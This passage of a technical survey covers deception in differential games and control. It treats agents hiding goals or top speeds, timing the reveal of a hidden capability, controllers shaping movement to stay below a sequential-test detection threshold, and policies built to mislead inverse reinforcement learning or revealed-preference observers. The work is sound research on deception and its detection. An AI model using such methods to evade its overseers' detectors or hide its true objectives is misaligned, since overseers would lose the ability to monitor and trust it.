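Ghimire and colleagues (2024) turn Hexner's game into a simplified one-on-one football contest. An agent tries to finish closer to one of two goals than a defender does, and loses outright if the defender gets within 0.05 units of the agent on a field 2 units wide. They prove that the game still has a value with this constraint. Each player has a position and a velocity in two dimensions, so the game has eight state variables and a belief. To approximate the value, they work backwards through ten time steps, training a neural network at each step on about half a million sampled combinations of state and belief.

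Without the constraint, the agent following Hexner's formula hides its goal until time 0.4 in a game that ends at time 1. With the constraint, waiting that long would get the agent caught. In the computed solution, it avoids the defender while heading for its goal, and sometimes chooses its moves at random. Ghimire and colleagues also varied the agent's starting position and measured how long the defender took to become certain of the goal. The agent tended to conceal its goal when it started equally far from both goals. A fixed rule for ambiguity would also have it hide there, but in this solution the concealment results from the agent trying to win.

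The computed strategy for the defender is less reliable because the calculation has an extra dimension and larger numerical errors. The examples are also small compared with a real match, yet the method still takes a lot of computation.

*Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2025) reduces one part of that computation. Solvers developed for games like poker consider every available action, so their computing time grows with the number of actions, and a continuous control such as a steering angle has infinitely many. An informed player with two types needs at most two actions at any moment, so the new solver searches directly for those two and their probabilities. On a one-step version of Hexner's game, the older solvers took longer as the number of available actions rose from 16 to 144, while the new solver's computing time didn't depend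 on that number. On a four-step version, the new solver came much closer to the known solution than Deep CFR, a solver that uses neural networks. However, Deep CFR had only 9 or 16 actions to choose from, which probably explains some of its error. The new solver's search also isn't guaranteed to find the best pair of actions in harder games.

### Pretending to be slow

Hexner's informed player hides a goal, but an agent can also hide its capabilities. In *Deception in Differential Games*, Shishika, Von Moll and colleagues (2024) study a simple case, a hidden top speed. A turret stands at the centre of a circle, and two agents approach from outside. An agent scores by reaching the circle, and the turret removes an agent by pointing at it. The agents have the same top speed, which is either high or low. The turret always sees their positions and current speeds, but doesn't know whether they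 could go faster.

In most pursuit games an agent should always move at full speed. Here that can be a mistake, because the turret's best first move may depend on the top speed. In one of their examples, the number of agents that get through is:

| Turret's first move | Agents are slow | Agents are fast |
|---|---|---|
| Clockwise, hoping to catch both | 0 | 2 |
| Anticlockwise, to be sure of one | 1 | 1 |

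A turret that knew the agents' speed would stop both if they were slow and let one through if they were fast. If fast agents move at the slow speed, the turret has to guess which type it faces. Both types fly the same course, the one that would be best for a fast agent facing the turret alone. As they approach, the range of directions that let the turret still choose between its plan for slow agents and its plan for fast ones shrinks and disappears. If the turret has chosen the plan for slow agents by then, fast agents speed up and both get through. If it has chosen the plan for fast agents, one slow agent gets through that the turret could have stopped. Neither type risks anything, since each can still get the result it would have had if the turret knew its speed.

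Shishika and colleagues give the turret no prior, so they don't calculate how much the secret is worth on average. The table gives a simple estimate if we assume the turret has a prior $q$ that the agents are fast. The turret then expects $2q$ agents to get through if it gambles and 1 if it plays safe, so the agents can count on the smaller of the two. If the turret knew the speed, an average of $q$ agents would get through. The secret is therefore worth half an agent at $q=1/2$, and less the surer the turret is in either direction. The smaller of $2q$ and 1 is a concave function of $q$, which is the condition under which Aumann and Maschler's informed player hides everything.

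Hiding their speed gives the agents no advantage in many starting positions. The turret may be able to catch both agents even if they are fast, neither even if they are slow, or exactly one at either speed. If it can't catch any fast agents, it loses nothing by assuming they are slow. In other positions, the same first move is right for both speeds, so the turret doesn't have to guess.

The turret can sometimes escape even when the two speeds call for opposite moves. There may be a range of directions from which it could still catch either agent if both were fast, and reaching that range in time removes the dilemma. While the agents pretend to be slow, each edge of the range closes in at a rate of at most $\nu_{\text{slow}}/\nu_{\text{fast}}$, the ratio of the two speeds. If the turret turns at a rate of 1, it can get there exactly when

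$$\frac{\nu_{\text{slow}}}{\nu_{\text{fast}}}\times(\text{angle to the middle of the range})\;\le\;\text{half its width}.$$

With speeds of 0.3 and 0.7 and a half-width of 0.2 radians, a turret within about 0.47 radians of the middle can avoid having to guess. Shishika and colleagues prove that if the turret is any farther away, the agents can force it to guess, provided that the speeds call for opposite moves and the turret could catch one fast agent or two slow ones. They map these areas for one position of the turret and one of the agents, and conclude that the dilemma isn't rare. The map shows a sizeable area where the dilemma occurs, but also large areas where a hidden speed makes no difference, and the proportions change with the starting position and speeds.

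### Choosing a revelation time in advance

The turret game relies on a particular geometry. Milzman and Maity (2026), in *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, look for the best *revelation time* for a hidden capability in LQ games more generally. Their informed player has one of two types, which differ in how strongly its controls act on its motion. The opponent sees the motion but not the controls, so it learns nothing while both types move identically and knows the type for certain as soon as their movements differ.

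They prove that any equilibrium in their model has a concealment phase, in which both types move alike, followed by open play. To find the best length for the first phase, work backwards. Solve the Riccati equation for each type as if the opponent knew it, which gives matrices $P_1$ and $P_2$. If the types reveal themselves at time $s$, the expected value of the game from then on depends on the weighted average

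$$\bar P(s)=\pi_1P_1(s)+\pi_2P_2(s),$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the prior probabilities. Use $\bar P(s)$ as the final cost of another LQ game that runs from the start to time $s$. In this game, the effort charged for a movement is the average of what the two types need to produce it. A second Riccati equation gives the value of the whole plan. The only remaining question is which $s$ makes that value highest for the informed player, and a computer can answer it by trying many values.

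In their pursuit-evasion example, a pursuer starts at (0, 0) and an evader at (1, 10), and the game lasts 10 time units. The evader wants to end the game as far from the pursuer as possible. Its controls are 1.5 times as effective along one axis as along the other, and the pursuer thinks either axis is equally likely to be the stronger one. During the game, the pursuer's control effectiveness falls from about 1.0 to 0.2 while the evader's rises from about 0.15 to 0.8, with the changeover centred on time 5.

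Moving at a given speed along the strong axis takes 44% of the effort needed along the weak one. An evader hiding its type has to give up this advantage, because favouring its strong axis would reveal which one it is. Early in the game, the evader gives up little by hiding because it can hardly move, and the pursuer is still strong enough to make good use of the information. Later, the evader can move more easily and the pursuer is weaker. Milzman and Maity tried four versions of this shift, from gradual to abrupt, and in all of them the best plan was to hide for part of the game and then reveal. The more abrupt the shift, the closer the best revelation time came to 5 and the more the evader gained by hiding. They plot the gains but don't give numerical values.

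The evader commits to this plan before it learns its own type. This suits a manufacturer that programs a whole fleet in advance, or a commander who sets the rules before knowing which vehicle will fly. A pilot who already knows the vehicle's strong axis may prefer to reveal it earlier. In the example, nearly all the initial distance between the players lies along one axis, so the two types probably don't benefit equally from waiting. Milzman and Maity leave this question to future work, along with how the pursuer should react to a movement that neither type was supposed to make. They also haven't established when an equilibrium exists, so the revelation times they calculate are only candidates. Their players can't randomise, so the model rules out the partial revelation that was best in the raid game.

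## How far can a controller distort its movements before an adversary notices?

In the linear-quadratic (LQ) game with hidden types, the opponent knew the agent's type as soon as the two types moved differently, because nothing else could have caused the difference. Wind also moves real drones, so an observer can mistake a small deliberate push for a gust until it has enough data to tell them apart. Kim and colleagues work out how hard an LQ agent can push in the meantime when the observer uses the *sequential probability ratio test*, a standard statistical tool.

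### Comparing two explanations

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test. Here, the test compares two hypotheses, honest flight and a suspected pattern of pushes, using their *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the flight so far under the pattern divided by its probability under honest control. The observer keeps watching until the ratio reaches an upper threshold and they conclude the controller is deceptive, or it reaches a lower threshold and they conclude it is honest.

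Suppose gusts shift a drone north or south by a random amount at each step, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the suspected pattern is a push of 1 metre north every time. If the drone ends a step $y$ metres north of where honest control would have put it, the logarithm of the ratio changes by

$$\frac{y^2}{2}-\frac{(y-1)^2}{2}=y-\tfrac12.$$

Readings of 1.4, 0.2 and 1.9 metres add 0.9, −0.3 and 1.4, for a total of 2.0. The readings are therefore $e^{2.0}$, or about seven, times as likely under the pattern as under honest flight.

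The thresholds depend on the error rates the observer will tolerate. If $a$ is the accepted chance of accusing an honest agent and $b$ the accepted chance of clearing a deceptive one, the upper threshold is $(1-b)/a$ and the lower one is $b/(1-a)$. With both at 1%, the thresholds are 99 and 1/99. The upper threshold limits false accusations because the ratio averages 1 when the agent is honest, so the chance that it ever reaches 99 on an honest flight is at most 1/99, however long the observer watches.

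That guarantee is 1.01%, slightly above the intended 1%. The gap grows when the observer tolerates more missed deceptions. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (Ho and Thomas, 2026), which adapts the test for online experiments, gives an example with an intended false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20%, where the upper threshold alone guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 6.25%.

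In the wind example, the logarithm falls by ½ per step on average if the drone is honest and rises by ½ if it follows the pattern. The logarithm must change by $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ to reach a threshold, which takes about 9 steps. A test that fixes the number of readings in advance needs 22 for the same error rates. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) proves that the sequential test saves between 36% and 75% of the observations when the two error rates are equal, and 58% when both are 1%.

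### Putting the test into the agent's cost

The agent in Kim and colleagues' model has a velocity and a position. One control changes the velocity, and a second, $\beta$, pushes the position directly. The agent's task is to keep its velocity close to a planned schedule without much effort. Position doesn't affect the task cost, so an honest agent never uses $\beta$. The deceptive pattern sets a push $F$ at each step as a weighted sum of the current velocity and position.

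With $\ell_T$ for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at the end of the flight, the agent minimises

$$J_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_T].$$

The minus sign is deliberate, even though it rewards the agent for producing evidence of its own deception. The pushes that raise the ratio are the ones that resemble the pattern, so the reward gets the agent to distort its movement in the intended way. To keep the deception hidden, the agent separately chooses the intensity $\lambda$ small enough that the ratio is unlikely to reach the upper threshold. The agent wants the observer to accept the corrupted data as sound and use them in later analysis; it isn't trying to suggest a particular false goal.

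The problem stays linear-quadratic because the noise is Gaussian. The logarithm of a Gaussian probability is a constant minus a square, so each step's contribution to $\ell_T$ is the difference between two squares, as in the wind example. The one difficulty is that these squares contain the coming gust, which the agent can't know when it chooses its push. Gusts average zero and don't depend on the agent's choices, so they cancel in the expected value:

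$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_T]=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t\big[\beta_t^2-(\beta_t-F_t)^2\big],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the position. Everything in the sum is quadratic in the current state and action. The agent can therefore add it to the running cost and find the best control with a Riccati recursion.

### The trade-off in a single step

A simplified case shows most of what happens. Take one step, one dimension and a fixed number $F$, and ignore how the push affects later steps. If $R$ is the penalty on pushing, the agent minimises

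$$\frac{R\beta^2}{2}-\frac{\lambda}{2\sigma^2}\,(2F\beta-F^2).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\beta=\frac{\lambda}{R\sigma^2}\,F.$$

At $\lambda=R\sigma^2$, the largest value that the model allows, the agent plays the full pattern. Write $c=\lambda/(R\sigma^2)$ for the share of the pattern it plays at lower intensities. The push adds $\tfrac12Rc^2F^2$ to the task cost, so doubling $\lambda$ doubles the distortion and quadruples what the agent pays for it. The expected evidence is

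$$\frac{F^2}{\sigma^2}\Big(c-\tfrac12\Big),$$

which favours "no deception" until $\lambda$ reaches half its maximum. Up to that point the push is closer to zero than to the full pattern, and the test can only choose between those two.

Over several steps there is a complication. Apart from the ordinary costs of velocity control, the running cost rearranges into

$$\frac R2(\beta-cF)^2+\frac R2\,c(1-c)F^2.$$

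The first term alone would give the single-step answer. The second penalizes states where the pattern calls for a large push, so the agent has a reason to steer towards states where $F$ is small. Its pushes can then be larger than $cF$, and its velocity changes too.

This second term is zero at $c=0$ and $c=1$. Kim and colleagues prove that in one dimension, at both values, the agent pushes by either 0 or $F$ and controls its velocity by the same rule. Above $c=1$ the term is negative, so the agent would benefit from seeking out places where the pattern is large, and the problem might have no solution.

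### Twenty simulated steps

Kim and colleagues' simulated agent starts at position 4 with velocity 1, and its planned velocity falls steadily to zero over 20 steps. The penalty on pushing is 10 and the noise variance is 0.05, so the maximum $\lambda$ is 0.5. The full pattern is half the velocity minus a tenth of the position. On an undisturbed honest flight, this pattern would start with a forward push of 0.1 and end with a backward push of 1.42. The last push is more than six times the standard deviation of the noise, so an observer would need little or no statistical analysis to spot it.

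The weak distortion, with $\lambda=0.04$ (8% of the maximum), kept the chance of detection below 2% at each step, as estimated from 20,000 simulated flights. Over twenty steps, the chance of detection could reach nearly 40% if the ratio crossed the threshold in different flights each time. The true figure must be far lower, because the ratio almost never reached the threshold in a separate plot of 500 flights.

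Kim and colleagues compared stronger distortions by running one flight at each intensity through identical gusts. The ratio stayed below the threshold at $\lambda=0.1$ and reached it at 0.2 and above. The single-step formula gives a turning point of 0.25. Luck may explain some of the difference, given the single flights, but the extra steering probably explains more. By a rough calculation from the published settings, an agent with $\lambda=0.2$ pushes by more than half of the pattern for most of the flight.

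The chance of detection also has a mathematical upper bound that needs no simulation. At $\lambda=0.04$ it guarantees only that the chance is below 90% at each step, which is too loose to be much help to an operator choosing a distortion for this flight. The proof bounds two random parts of the log ratio separately and adds the results, ignoring their correlation. Kim and colleagues suggest using the bound when somebody needs a proof, or when the tolerated chance is too small to estimate by simulation.

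The simulated observer has a weakness that the agent doesn't exploit. With these settings, an honest agent's ratio falls to 1/99 after about six steps. An observer who follows Wald's rule then stops testing and trusts the data. An agent could exploit this by flying honestly for those six steps and using the full pattern for the other 14.

The adversary's obvious defence is to keep testing after either threshold is crossed. Six honest steps would then no longer give the agent any freedom. Statisticians have methods for this, called *changepoint detection*, for finding when a process starts behaving differently. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) reviews the mathematician Gary Lorden's work on both changepoint detection and Wald's test.

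### An observer who sees only the position

*Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems*, the continuous-time version from 2025, has the same structure and the same formula for the maximum $\lambda$. The observer sees position but not velocity, so the pattern depends on position alone. A system of six differential equations replaces the recursion.

In one experiment, the pattern oscillates and the maximum $\lambda$ is 0.625. The table compares averages over 10,000 simulated flights with the single-step formula's predictions from the first row.

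| $\lambda$ | Task cost, simulated | Task cost, formula | Expected log ratio, simulated | Expected log ratio, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | – | −97.0 | – |
| 0.025 | 0.44 | 0.43 | −87.3 | −89.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.72 | −78.1 | −81.5 |
| 0.075 | 1.32 | 1.20 | −69.6 | −73.7 |

The simulated increases in task cost are 0.11, 0.45 and 0.99, almost exactly in the 1 : 4 : 9 ratio the formula predicts. An agent playing only 12% of the pattern has four times the task cost of an honest one, so this cost may stop it from playing more of the pattern long before the risk of detection does.

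This observer can't calculate the log ratios in the table, because they depend on the velocity, which it can't see. The ratios instead come from the agent's idea of how an observer might reason. The 2025 model also doesn't give a probability of detection. Kim and colleagues let the observer see the full state, including the velocity, and add an analysis of detection.

The 2025 work also gives the observer a way to counter the deception. Infiltrators find out which pattern the agent is using and can swap it for another, though the agent gets suspicious if the new pattern differs too much from the old one. In a simulation with $\lambda$ at 89% of its maximum, two rounds of swapping brought the agent's task cost and expected log ratio close to their honest values.

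The observer chooses each replacement to try to lower the expected log ratio. This is sensible when $\lambda$ is above half its maximum. *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems* proves that having no pattern would then be at least a local optimum if the agent's suspicion were no obstacle. When $\lambda$ is below half its maximum, the single-step formula instead implies that a larger pattern makes the log ratio more negative, even though the agent's pushes also grow. An observer who wanted clean data would therefore make the data less clean, while the test result looked more reassuring.

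### Testing for the wrong push

The wind example shows the problem. Suppose the drone pushes itself 1 metre north at every step, whatever size of push the observer tests for. An observer who tests for a 1-metre push gains ½ per step on average, while one who tests for a 2-metre push gains nothing. One who tests for a 10-metre push loses 40 per step on average and clears the drone almost immediately.

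Kim and colleagues' observer makes a milder version of this mistake. It knows the pattern but tests for it at full strength, while the agent plays a weak version, so neither of the hypotheses it compares is true. Kim and colleagues call their analysis the worst case for the agent because the observer knows the form of the deception. An observer who also knew $\lambda$, or who allowed for $\lambda$ being unknown, would be worse for the agent.

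Let the observer test for a share $g$ of the pattern while the agent plays a share $c$. In the single-step model, the average gain per step is

$$\frac{F^2}{\sigma^2}\Big(gc-\frac{g^2}{2}\Big).$$

This average gain is positive whenever $g$ is less than $2c$, and reaches its maximum of $c^2F^2/2\sigma^2$ when $g=c$. A test matched to the distortion therefore gains evidence at every step on average, however weak the distortion is. The maximum gain is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between deceptive and honest movement, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. According to *The optimal betting wealth growth rate* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026), this is the fastest long-run growth any valid test can achieve with repeated independent observations, under certain conditions. A single, fully specified model of honest movement meets those conditions.

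The next table applies this to the wind example, where the full pattern is as large as a typical gust. The values of $\lambda$ are those that would give the same share in Kim and colleagues' simulation.

| Share of the pattern | Added task cost (full pattern = 100) | Evidence per step, full-strength test | Evidence per step, matched test | Average steps for the matched test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
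| 8% ($\lambda=0.04$) | 0.6 | −0.42 | +0.003 | 1,400 |
| 20% ($\lambda=0.1$) | 4 | −0.30 | +0.02 | 225 |
| 40% ($\lambda=0.2$) | 16 | −0.10 | +0.08 | 56 |
| 50% ($\lambda=0.25$) | 25 | 0 | +0.125 | 36 |
| 100% ($\lambda=0.5$) | 100 | +0.50 | +0.50 | 9 |

The weakest distortion is still very hard to detect. Doerks and colleagues show that the number of observations a test needs grows with the inverse square of the signal-to-noise ratio, so a distortion at 8% strength takes about 156 times as long to detect as one at full strength. A single 20-step flight is far too short. But if an operator flew once a day with the same weak distortion, an observer who kept the records would have the 1,400 steps needed to detect it after 70 flights, or about ten weeks.

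Kim and colleagues' pattern is stronger relative to the noise than the one in the wind example, and their agent pushes harder than the single-step formula implies. Even so, a rough calculation suggests that a matched test would typically raise the ratio only to about 4 by the end of their flight at $\lambda=0.04$, far short of 99. The claim of stealth therefore probably holds for a single flight, mainly because the distortion is small and the flight is short. Both would also protect the agent against a better observer.

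At intermediate strengths the choice of test matters much more. With 40% of the pattern, the full-strength test drifts towards clearing the agent, while the matched test drifts towards catching it. At 50% the full-strength test has no drift and reaches one threshold or the other by chance. In the wind example, this takes about 21 steps with 1% error rates, roughly the same as the 22 steps of a fixed-length test. With 0.1% error rates it takes about 48 steps, compared with 38 for the fixed-length test.

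Optimal sequential tests can thus be slower than ordinary ones when neither hypothesis is right. *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem* (2026) starts from this point and looks for tests with a better worst case. Ho and Thomas limit the delay by setting a maximum length and accepting "no effect" if the test is still undecided by then. That is reasonable for testing a new web page, but an observer who did the same when facing a deceiver would decide every unresolved case in the deceiver's favor.

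An observer who doesn't know the strength $\lambda$ can test for several strengths at once. *Nearly Minimax One-Sided Mixture-Based Sequential Tests* (2011) studies tests that take a weighted average of the likelihood ratios for a list of alternatives. Suppose the observer lists ten strengths with equal weights, one of which is correct. The average is at least a tenth of the matched ratio, so it reaches 99 by the time the matched ratio reaches 990. Since $\ln 990$ is about 6.9 and $\ln 99$ about 4.6, this takes at most about 50% longer. Not knowing $\lambda$ is therefore a minor handicap, but not knowing the pattern would be a much bigger one, because there is no obvious limit to the number of possible patterns.

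The observer could also look at the agent's velocity as well as the pushes. The velocity control does not affect the ratio, because it is the same under both hypotheses. Yet at intermediate values of $\lambda$ the agent also changes its velocity, for instance by flying more slowly to stay where the pattern is small. To use this clue, the observer would need some idea of the velocity an honest agent would choose, which depends on the private objective the observer is trying to learn.

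### Does the distortion mislead anyone?

Avoiding detection is only useful if the accepted data then lead the observer astray, and Kim and colleagues did not measure whether they do.

The benefit may not be large. In the wind example, an 8% distortion is a push of 8 centimetres. An observer who averages 20 readings to estimate the drone's usual drift has a standard error of 22 centimetres from the gusts alone, so the push makes little difference to the estimate. A distortion too weak for a matched test to detect in the available data is generally also too weak to shift an estimate of that distortion much beyond its ordinary error.

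Estimates of other quantities may be more sensitive to distortion. The LQ drone at the start corrected 0.618 of its deviation at each step, which showed that it weighed deviation and effort equally. If a distortion made that correction look 8% smaller, the observer would underestimate the drone's weight on deviation by 25%. Methods for estimating a cost function can amplify small errors in this way, though they also amplify the errors caused by the gusts.

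The agent could choose its distortion based on such sensitivities. But Kim and colleagues' agent takes the pattern as given, and $\lambda$ rewards it for resembling that pattern whether or not the resemblance changes what the observer concludes.

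## Can a controller mislead an adversary that learns its reward or its dynamics from data?

A distortion is more likely to mislead an adversary if the controller designs it around how the adversary draws conclusions. An adversary with a short list of possible goals only has to pick one, but without a list it can try to estimate the controller's whole reward function. Computer scientists call this *inverse reinforcement learning*, and control engineers call the corresponding search for a cost function *inverse optimal control*.

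The data are usually trajectories, which record the states the agent visited and the actions it took. The observer normally knows the dynamics and assumes that the agent is good at maximizing its own reward. It often treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as arrivals at the hospital or blocks flown over water, and estimates the weights. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* considers three methods for learning the reward. *Apprenticeship learning* looks for a reward whose best policy reproduces the agent's average features. *Maximum entropy* inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward, and picks the weights that make the observed trajectories most probable. The third method, a deep version of maximum entropy, replaces the weighted sum with a neural network.

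### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The LQ drone's steady correction revealed only the ratio of its controller's weights on deviation and effort, because weights of 10 and 10 produce the same correction as weights of 1 and 1. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) notes that infinitely many rewards can explain what an observer sees. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains that a choice shows only which option ranks highest, so any change to the utilities that preserves the ranking fits equally well.

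This ambiguity alone does not protect the agent. An attacker that knows the hospital matters more than the harbour doesn't need to know whether a hospital delivery is worth 10 or 100. Chirra and colleagues therefore judge an estimated reward by whether it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or at least has the same best policies.

To mislead the adversary, the agent has to behave as if its reward ranked the options differently. It loses little reward by doing this when two options are nearly equal. If a hospital delivery is worth 10 and a harbour delivery 9.9, a drone that always chooses the harbour loses 1% of its reward, and the adversary wrongly infers that the harbour delivery is worth more.

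### Why noise may not hide a reward

*Differential privacy* adds random noise to a computation so that a small change in the input hardly changes the probability of any output. An agent can add such noise while computing its policy, which makes it hard to tell which of several similar rewards produced the policy. Kim and colleagues point out that differential privacy is meant to leave the observer uncertain, while their form of deception is meant to make it confident of something false. They also say that differential privacy protects against many kinds of inference at once.

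Chirra and colleagues object that this guarantee protects the wrong thing. Suppose deliveries to the hospital, the harbour and an airfield are worth 10, 6 and 2. Noise may stop an observer from distinguishing these values from 10.1, 6.1 and 1.9, but both sets rank the depots in the same order, so hiding the difference between them does not hide the ranking. *How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (2021) attacked private policies with inverse reinforcement learning and, according to Chirra and colleagues, showed that the quality of the estimated reward did not depend on how much noise the agent added.

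Another weakness of deliberate randomness is that the frequency of each choice can reveal the reward. One method chooses the most random policy that still earns a required average reward. With the three depots, the drone then picks each one with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the value of a delivery there and $\lambda$ depends on the required average. At $\lambda=0.1$ it goes to the hospital 47% of the time, the harbour 32% and the airfield 21%, and earns 7.0 on average. An observer who counts enough flights can rank the depots correctly by value. The logarithms of the three percentages are evenly spaced, so the observer can also work out that the three values are evenly spaced.

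Chirra and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in MDPs generally. When a maximum entropy observer knows the exact visit frequencies, the reward it estimates ranks every policy correctly, provided the agent earns more than it would by acting completely at random. The observer's model of the agent has the same form as the agent's policy, so the observer can invert it to estimate the reward. In their experiments, ten demonstrations were enough for the observer to find a policy almost as good as the true optimum. They also point out that methods such as the one in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* hide a goal on a single trip but can leak the reward over many trips.

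In their alternative, Max Misinformation, the agent maximises an *anti-reward*, which favours behaviour unlike its best policy, while keeping its true average reward above a chosen minimum. If the anti-reward favours the airfield and the drone must still average a true reward of 7.0, it flies to the hospital about 63% of the time and to the airfield otherwise. The observer then ranks the airfield above the harbour but still puts the hospital first. To make the airfield look as good as the hospital, the operator would have to accept an average true reward of 6.

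Chirra and colleagues compared Max Misinformation with a privacy method that adds noise during learning. They measured the correlation between the true and estimated rewards, which is lower when the reward is better hidden. In three test environments, the correlations were 0.31, 0.09 and 0.11 with noise. One version of Max Misinformation did slightly better, with 0.30, 0.03 and 0.05, but another did worse, with 0.67, 0.22 and 0.34. These figures don't show that deception hides a reward much better than noise. Deception has a clearer advantage in letting the operator set the minimum reward directly, whereas the reward under noise varied widely between runs.

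They also tested observers who knew about the deception. These observers sorted the places the agent visited into clusters and estimated a reward from just one cluster, either a random one or the one where the agent spent the most time. Both kinds did worse than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. But neither tried to work out which rewards would lead an agent using Max Misinformation to behave this way, so the tests are weak evidence of how an observer who knows the method in detail would do.

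### Three forms of reward deception

*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* controls the estimate through the expected visits $x(s,a)$, the same variables as in Savas and colleagues' linear programs, with later visits discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. All three learning methods depend on these visits. Let $x^*$ be the visits under the best honest plan. The agent maximises its reward plus one of three terms, in which $\beta$ sets the strength of the deception:

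- *Diversionary deception* adds $\beta\sum(x-x^*)^2$, which rewards any departure from the honest plan. The aim is for the adversary to reach some wrong conclusion, no matter which.
- *Targeted deception* subtracts $\beta\sum(x-x_{\text{tar}})^2$, where $x_{\text{tar}}$ is a pattern of visits that points to a chosen false goal.
- *Equivocal deception* subtracts $\beta(X_{\text{goal}}-X_{\text{decoy}})^2$, where each $X$ is the total number of visits to that set of states. The true goal and the decoy should then explain the behaviour equally well.

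The agent must also visit its true goal a minimum number of times. Standard quadratic programming solves the targeted and equivocal problems efficiently. The diversionary problem is harder in general because it rewards distance, so a solver can get stuck at one extreme plan when another is better.

A short argument limits the lost reward. The honest plan gets a diversionary bonus of zero. The deceptive plan must have at least as high a total, so the reward it gives up can't exceed its bonus, $\beta\sum(x-x^*)^2$. The discounted visits always add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which limits how large that sum can be. With $R^*$ for the honest reward, the share of reward lost is at most

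$$\frac{\beta}{R^*}\Big(\sum x^*(s,a)^2+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big).$$

For equivocal deception, the limit is $\frac{\beta}{R^*}(X^*_{\text{goal}}-X^*_{\text{decoy}})^2$, so an honest plan that already visits the goal and the decoy equally often loses nothing. The limit for targeted deception is also proportional to $\beta$ and depends on the chosen target pattern.

The simulation has five machines on a network, some real and some decoys. Each machine is normal, targeted, exploited or breached, and can wait, defend or reset. The adversary observes 500 trajectories of 500 steps, estimates the rewards and attacks the machine that seems most valuable. The table gives results for the deep learning method over 100 runs. The diversionary test had two real machines, and the other tests had one real machine and two chosen decoys. The last column follows from the published bounds.

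| Form | $\beta$ | Runs with an attack on a real machine | Reward kept | Reward guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversionary | 0.4 | 0 | 99.07% | 67% |
| Targeted | 0.02 | 0 | 99.90% | 98% |
| Equivocal | 50 | 34 | 99.98% | 96% |

Without deception, the adversary attacked a real machine every time. The 34 attacks under equivocal deception are about what we would expect if the adversary were guessing among three equally plausible machines. In a diversionary test with only one real machine, the agent kept 98.04% of its reward, the lowest share at the strengths chosen for comparison.

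The defender probably lost so little reward through deception because each decoy earns only 1% of what a real machine earns, so changing the decoys' behaviour barely affects the total. A drone operator who has to send real flights to a decoy depot would lose more.

Stronger deception was not always safer. When there was one real machine, the adversary always found it at diversionary strengths up to 0.3 and never at 0.4 or 0.5. At 0.9, the adversary found it in 42 of 100 runs, about twice as often as random guessing would. An operator would therefore need to know the adversary's learning method well enough to test different strengths in advance.

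The adversary in these simulations does not expect deception, and the paper leaves adversaries that do expect it to future work. An adversary that knew the defender was using targeted deception could rule out the machine that looked most valuable.

### A radar that barely passes the test

A *cognitive radar* adapts its signals to the target it is tracking, for instance by measuring some aspects of the target's motion more precisely than others. A target that works out what the radar is optimising can interfere with the radar more effectively. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019) showed how an observer could detect that a radar is optimising, and ended by asking how to design "a smart radar that acts dumb".

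The detection method comes from *revealed preference* theory in economics, which provides a test of whether a shopper's purchases fit any consistent preferences. Suppose a shopper with $10 buys five oranges when apples cost $1 and oranges $2, then buys five apples when the prices are reversed. Each time, the other purchase would have cost only $5. If the shopper always wants more fruit, no consistent preferences explain both choices. Classical inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent is maximising something, as *Adversarial Radar Inference* (2020) points out. The revealed-preference test checks this first.

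For the radar, the target's manoeuvres $\alpha_t$ act as prices and the precision $\beta_t$ it chooses in each measurement mode acts as a purchase, with a budget of $\alpha_t^\top\beta_t\le 1$. According to Afriat's theorem, a series of responses fits some utility function exactly when there are numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t>0$ such that, for every pair of responses,

$$u_s-u_t\;\le\;\lambda_t\,\alpha_t^\top(\beta_s-\beta_t).$$

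Here $u_t$ is the utility of response $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is the value, per unit, of a little extra budget at that moment. The inequality means that the utility of response $s$ can't exceed that of response $t$ by more than $\lambda_t$ times the extra budget $s$ would have needed when the radar chose $t$. If the test succeeds, the adversary gets a set of utility functions that all fit the data.

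Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2021), in *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?*, design a radar that exploits this test to mislead the adversary. An honest radar's true utility satisfies the inequalities with plenty of slack and lies well inside the set, so the adversary has good reason to trust it. Their radar changes its responses just enough to reduce this slack to a chosen level. Its true utility still passes the test but lies near the edge of the set, where it looks like a poor explanation of the radar's responses.

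A small example shows why the radar can do this with little loss of performance. Suppose the radar has two measurement modes and its utility is $\sqrt{\beta(1)}+\sqrt{\beta(2)}$. One manoeuvre sets the prices at 1 and 2, and the next reverses them. For simplicity, $\lambda_t$ stays at its value without deception, about 0.61.

| Masking | First response | Second response | Slack | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
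| None | 0.67, 0.17 | 0.17, 0.67 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Half | 0.50, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.4% |
| Full | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 5.7% |

The radar masks its utility by reacting less to the changing prices. As with the LQ agent's pushes, halving the distortion cuts the performance loss to about a quarter.

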